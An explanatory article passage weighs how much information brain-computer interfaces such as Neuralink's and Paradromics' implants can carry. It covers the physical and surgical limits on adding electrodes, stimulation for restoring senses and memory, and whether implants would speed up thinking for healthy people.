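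Neuralink's best results are for moving a cursor. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024 with only 15 percent of his electrodes working. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second by a participant it calls P15. Chip.pl cautions that the company reported this result itself, and that laboratories use different tasks and calculations. In a common version of the test, people click on highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has 900 squares, each correct click conveys about 9.8 bits, so P15's rate would mean slightly more than one correct click per second.

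The rates below for handwriting and speech assume 1 bit per character and make no deduction for errors.

| Method | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| T15's cursor | 2.9 |
| T15's speech, 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Attempted speech at 78 words per minute | 6.5 |
| Looking at flickering targets, no implant | 7.9 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 |
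| Ordinary conversation, 160 words per minute | 13 |

### Is an implant faster than a mouse?

*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested 48 people without disabilities. With a mouse, they averaged 6.0 bits per second when the targets were in a line and 5.2 when they were in a circle. With the Brainfingers headband, which picks up mainly muscle and eye signals, they averaged about 0.4.

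These figures use Fitts' law, in which the difficulty of reaching a target of width w at distance d is:

difficulty = log₂(d/w + 1)

A target 2 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.75 seconds scores 5.3 bits per second. The researchers adjust the target width for how widely a person's clicks scatter. Neuralink calculates its score differently, so 11.32 bits per second doesn't mean that the implant is twice as fast as a mouse.

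Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that people without disabilities average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse on Neuralink's own measure. P15's record is 13 to 42 percent above that, but comparing one person's record with an average favours the implant. It is remarkable that a paralysed person can do this at all, but the result is weak evidence that a healthy person would gain anything from an implant.

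### What Paradromics measured at 200 bits per second

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports an information transfer rate of over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and over 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says this is more than 20 times the initial reported performance of implants like Neuralink's. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, a conference poster by Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), gives estimates of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and 1 for devices inside blood vessels.

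Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex and calculated how much information the recordings contained about which tones had been played. For a demonstration, they spelled out text by giving each letter its own sequence of five tones, then decoded the text from the sheep's brain activity, without the sheep having to understand or choose anything.

This is a reasonable test of hardware, because the researchers know exactly what signal went in. The test measures decodable neural information, so its result can't be compared directly with the rate at which P15 chooses targets. The result suggests that electrodes needn't limit communication to 10 bits per second, but it doesn't show how quickly a person could use them.

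### What stops engineers from adding electrodes

McGill's *2026 Annual Report* lists Neuralink's targets as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to the cortex's 16 billion would take 24 doublings, or nearly 170 years. Neuralink's planned growth is much faster, but 25,000 channels would still reach only a tiny fraction of the cortex.

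Information grows more slowly than the number of electrodes. If the extra electrodes pick up the same signal with independent noise, error falls with the square root of the total number. Going from 1,024 to 25,000 electrodes would cut the error by a factor of about five, which adds 2.3 bits of precision to each reading. Electrodes in areas that carry different information would add more.

Heat is another limit, because safety standards generally require the surface of an implant to stay within 2 °C of body temperature. If each channel used 25 microwatts, a thousand channels would use 25 milliwatts, but a million would use 25 watts, more than the brain itself uses. Engineers can save power by detecting spikes inside the implant and transmitting only those, though amplifying a million signals would still take energy.

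Electrodes also injure the tissue they enter. Supporting cells form a scar around each electrode, separating it from the neurons it is meant to record. Because an electrode detects spikes only from neurons within roughly a tenth of a millimetre, even a thin scar can weaken the signal. Flexible threads move with the brain and may cause less scarring, but they can slip out, as most of Arbaugh's did. T15's stiffer electrodes still worked well after nearly two years.

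Surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed 14 people in the BrainGate trials, who had lived with implants for more than 12,000 days in total, and found six serious problems related to the device but no infections inside the skull and no lasting disability. Neuralink reports no serious device-related harm among its 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), but that result in so few people is compatible with a true risk as high as 13 percent. A paralysed person might reasonably accept that risk to communicate again, but a healthy person who can already use a mouse has much less to gain.

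### Writing into the brain

Electrodes can also stimulate neurons, but a pulse of current makes many nearby cells fire together, along with axons passing through the area. Natural activity is much more selective, since neighbouring neurons often respond to different things. Stimulation therefore tends to produce simple sensations, such as a tap on a finger or a flash of light.

Simple sensations can still be useful. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm by stimulating the part of his cortex that represents his hand. The median time he took to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve of the inner ear, have at most about two dozen electrodes, yet many users can follow a telephone conversation. With practice, their brains learn to understand a signal much cruder than the one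 a healthy ear sends.

Vision is harder to restore. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp and colleagues drew letter shapes on the visual cortex by stimulating electrodes in sequence, much like tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind volunteers recognised up to 86 shapes per minute. Even if each shape had been one of 26 equally likely letters, that would be only 6.7 bits per second. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues put 96 electrodes into a blind woman's visual cortex, and she could identify some letters and the edges of objects.

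Implants in the eye can use the processing that the visual system still does. In 2025, Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a 378-pixel chip for people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before, though their sight was still far from normal.

People with healthy eyes and ears already receive millions of times more information than they act on, so another sensory channel probably wouldn't make them think faster. Angle agrees, although his company sells high-capacity implants.

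Writing a skill into the brain would be harder than producing a sensation. Jiang uses the example of playing the piano. Copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex to another person's wouldn't be enough, because the pattern would have to match the new person's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues found a related limit in monkeys that controlled a cursor with their neural activity. The monkeys learned new ways to control the cursor within hours if these used combinations of activity their brains already produced, but struggled if they required new combinations. Later work showed that monkeys could learn some new combinations over several days. Stimulation might speed up such learning, but nobody knows how to write a complete skill or a body of knowledge into the brain.

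Researchers have also sent signals from one brain to another. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* describes a game in which one player could see incoming rockets and the other had the firing control. Electrodes on the first player's scalp detected the decision to fire, and a magnetic pulse stimulated the second player's brain. Each decision conveyed only one bit, and the players could have communicated faster by telephone.

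### Is output the bottleneck?

Fortune reports that Musk sees medical use of implants as a first step towards widespread adoption by people without disabilities. His argument for giving implants to healthy people is that they think faster than they can type. If he is right, a good enough implant should let people express themselves many times faster.

For simple choices, the possible gain looks small. The 30-year-olds in the Scottish study took 539 milliseconds to choose one of four buttons. If pressing the button took 100 of those milliseconds and an implant removed that step, their rate would rise from 3.7 to 4.6 bits per second, a gain of 23 percent. Perceiving the signal and making the choice would take as long as before.

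T15 gained more from avoiding movement. His speed rose from about 30 words per minute to over 50 when he mouthed words instead of trying to speak aloud. But his illness had made speaking slow and tiring, so his improvement is weak evidence of how much a healthy speaker would gain.

Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would still carry only about 10 bits per second. Neuralink's record fits this prediction closely but isn't strong evidence for it, because the task measures how fast people can select targets on a screen, and the implant records from the part of the brain that controls movement. Such an implant might be slow only because movement commands are suited to a slow body.

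Jiang gives a possible reason for such a limit. Muscles contract by similar chemistry in all mammals, so brains may have evolved rhythms that match the speed of muscles. If intentions form at that pace, a brain-computer interface with faster output wouldn't speed them up much. This is plausible for movement but more speculative for abstract thought.

No one has measured whether people have an inner stream of thought much faster than speech. The low rates for memorising cards and inspecting a Rubik's cube are some evidence against a stream thousands of times faster, but those tasks measure how quickly people take information in. To settle the question, researchers would need to decode unexpressed thoughts and check that people recognised them as their own. An implant with access to more of the brain might make that experiment possible.

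Angle has a different reason for wanting high-capacity implants. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into one hoop when shown a picture of a cat and another when shown a dog. Each throw conveys only one bit, but a player who told a robot "left" or "right" instead would miss most of the fun. This is a good argument for restoring movement and sensation to people who have lost them, but it doesn't give healthy people a reason to expect faster thinking.

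AI can also let a user accomplish more with each bit. RBC-Ukraine's *Управління iPhone силою думки* describes a Neuralink user who silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then gives an instruction to Grok, an AI system, which carries it out on his computer. If an AI offers eight complete replies to an email, picking one takes 3 bits but may send a hundred words. A healthy person can get the same benefit by speaking or pressing a key.

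### What healthy people have gained so far

No published trial has implanted a BCI in healthy people to see whether it improves their thinking or communication. Experiments with healthy volunteers use external sensors, which receive a signal blurred by the skull. Even Ming and colleagues, whose volunteers averaged 7.9 bits per second, say BCIs remain far less efficient than touchscreens and keyboards.

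Meta has decoded sentences from nine volunteers as they typed inside a magnetic brain scanner, after ten hours of recording from each. The technique could eventually help people who can't move or speak. But the volunteers were typing the sentences, so the experiment couldn't show that reading the brain is faster than using a keyboard.

### Adding memory or computation instead

An implant might be more useful if it did some of the thinking, for example by helping the brain's own memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. They modelled the activity that accompanied each patient's successful memories, then stimulated the hippocampus with similar patterns. Scores on picture-memory tests rose by about 35 percent. In the same year Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues stimulated the temporal lobe whenever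 a decoder predicted that a patient was about to forget a word, and recall improved by 15 percent.

These are among the most promising results for cognitive implants, but epilepsy often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly restored a lost ability. The timing and location of the stimulation also matter. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found that memory got worse when they stimulated the hippocampus and the area beside it without a decoder.

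An implant could instead connect the brain to outside memory or software. Suppose someone wants to multiply 47 by 86. Two random two-digit numbers contain about 13 bits, and so does a random four-digit answer. At 10 bits per second in each direction, sending the question and receiving the answer would take about 2.6 seconds, however fast the calculator was. That is faster than ten seconds of mental arithmetic, but a phone provides much the same benefit. The person would still have to hold the answer in working memory to use it.

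To avoid this bottleneck, the added circuits would have to take part in thinking as another region of cortex does, a challenge that grafts of living tissue also face. The bundle that joins the two halves of the brain has about 200 million axons, nearly 200,000 for every electrode in Neuralink's implant. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* proposes closing the gap with tiny robots that would enter the brain through the bloodstream and monitor individual neurons and synapses, but nobody has built such robots.

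Even with enough connections, engineers would have to know which signals to exchange, or the brain would have to learn to use the new circuits. Cochlear implants show that adult brains can learn to interpret an unfamiliar signal, but the brain already has regions that process sound. Nobody has shown that an adult brain can incorporate an artificial region for reasoning.
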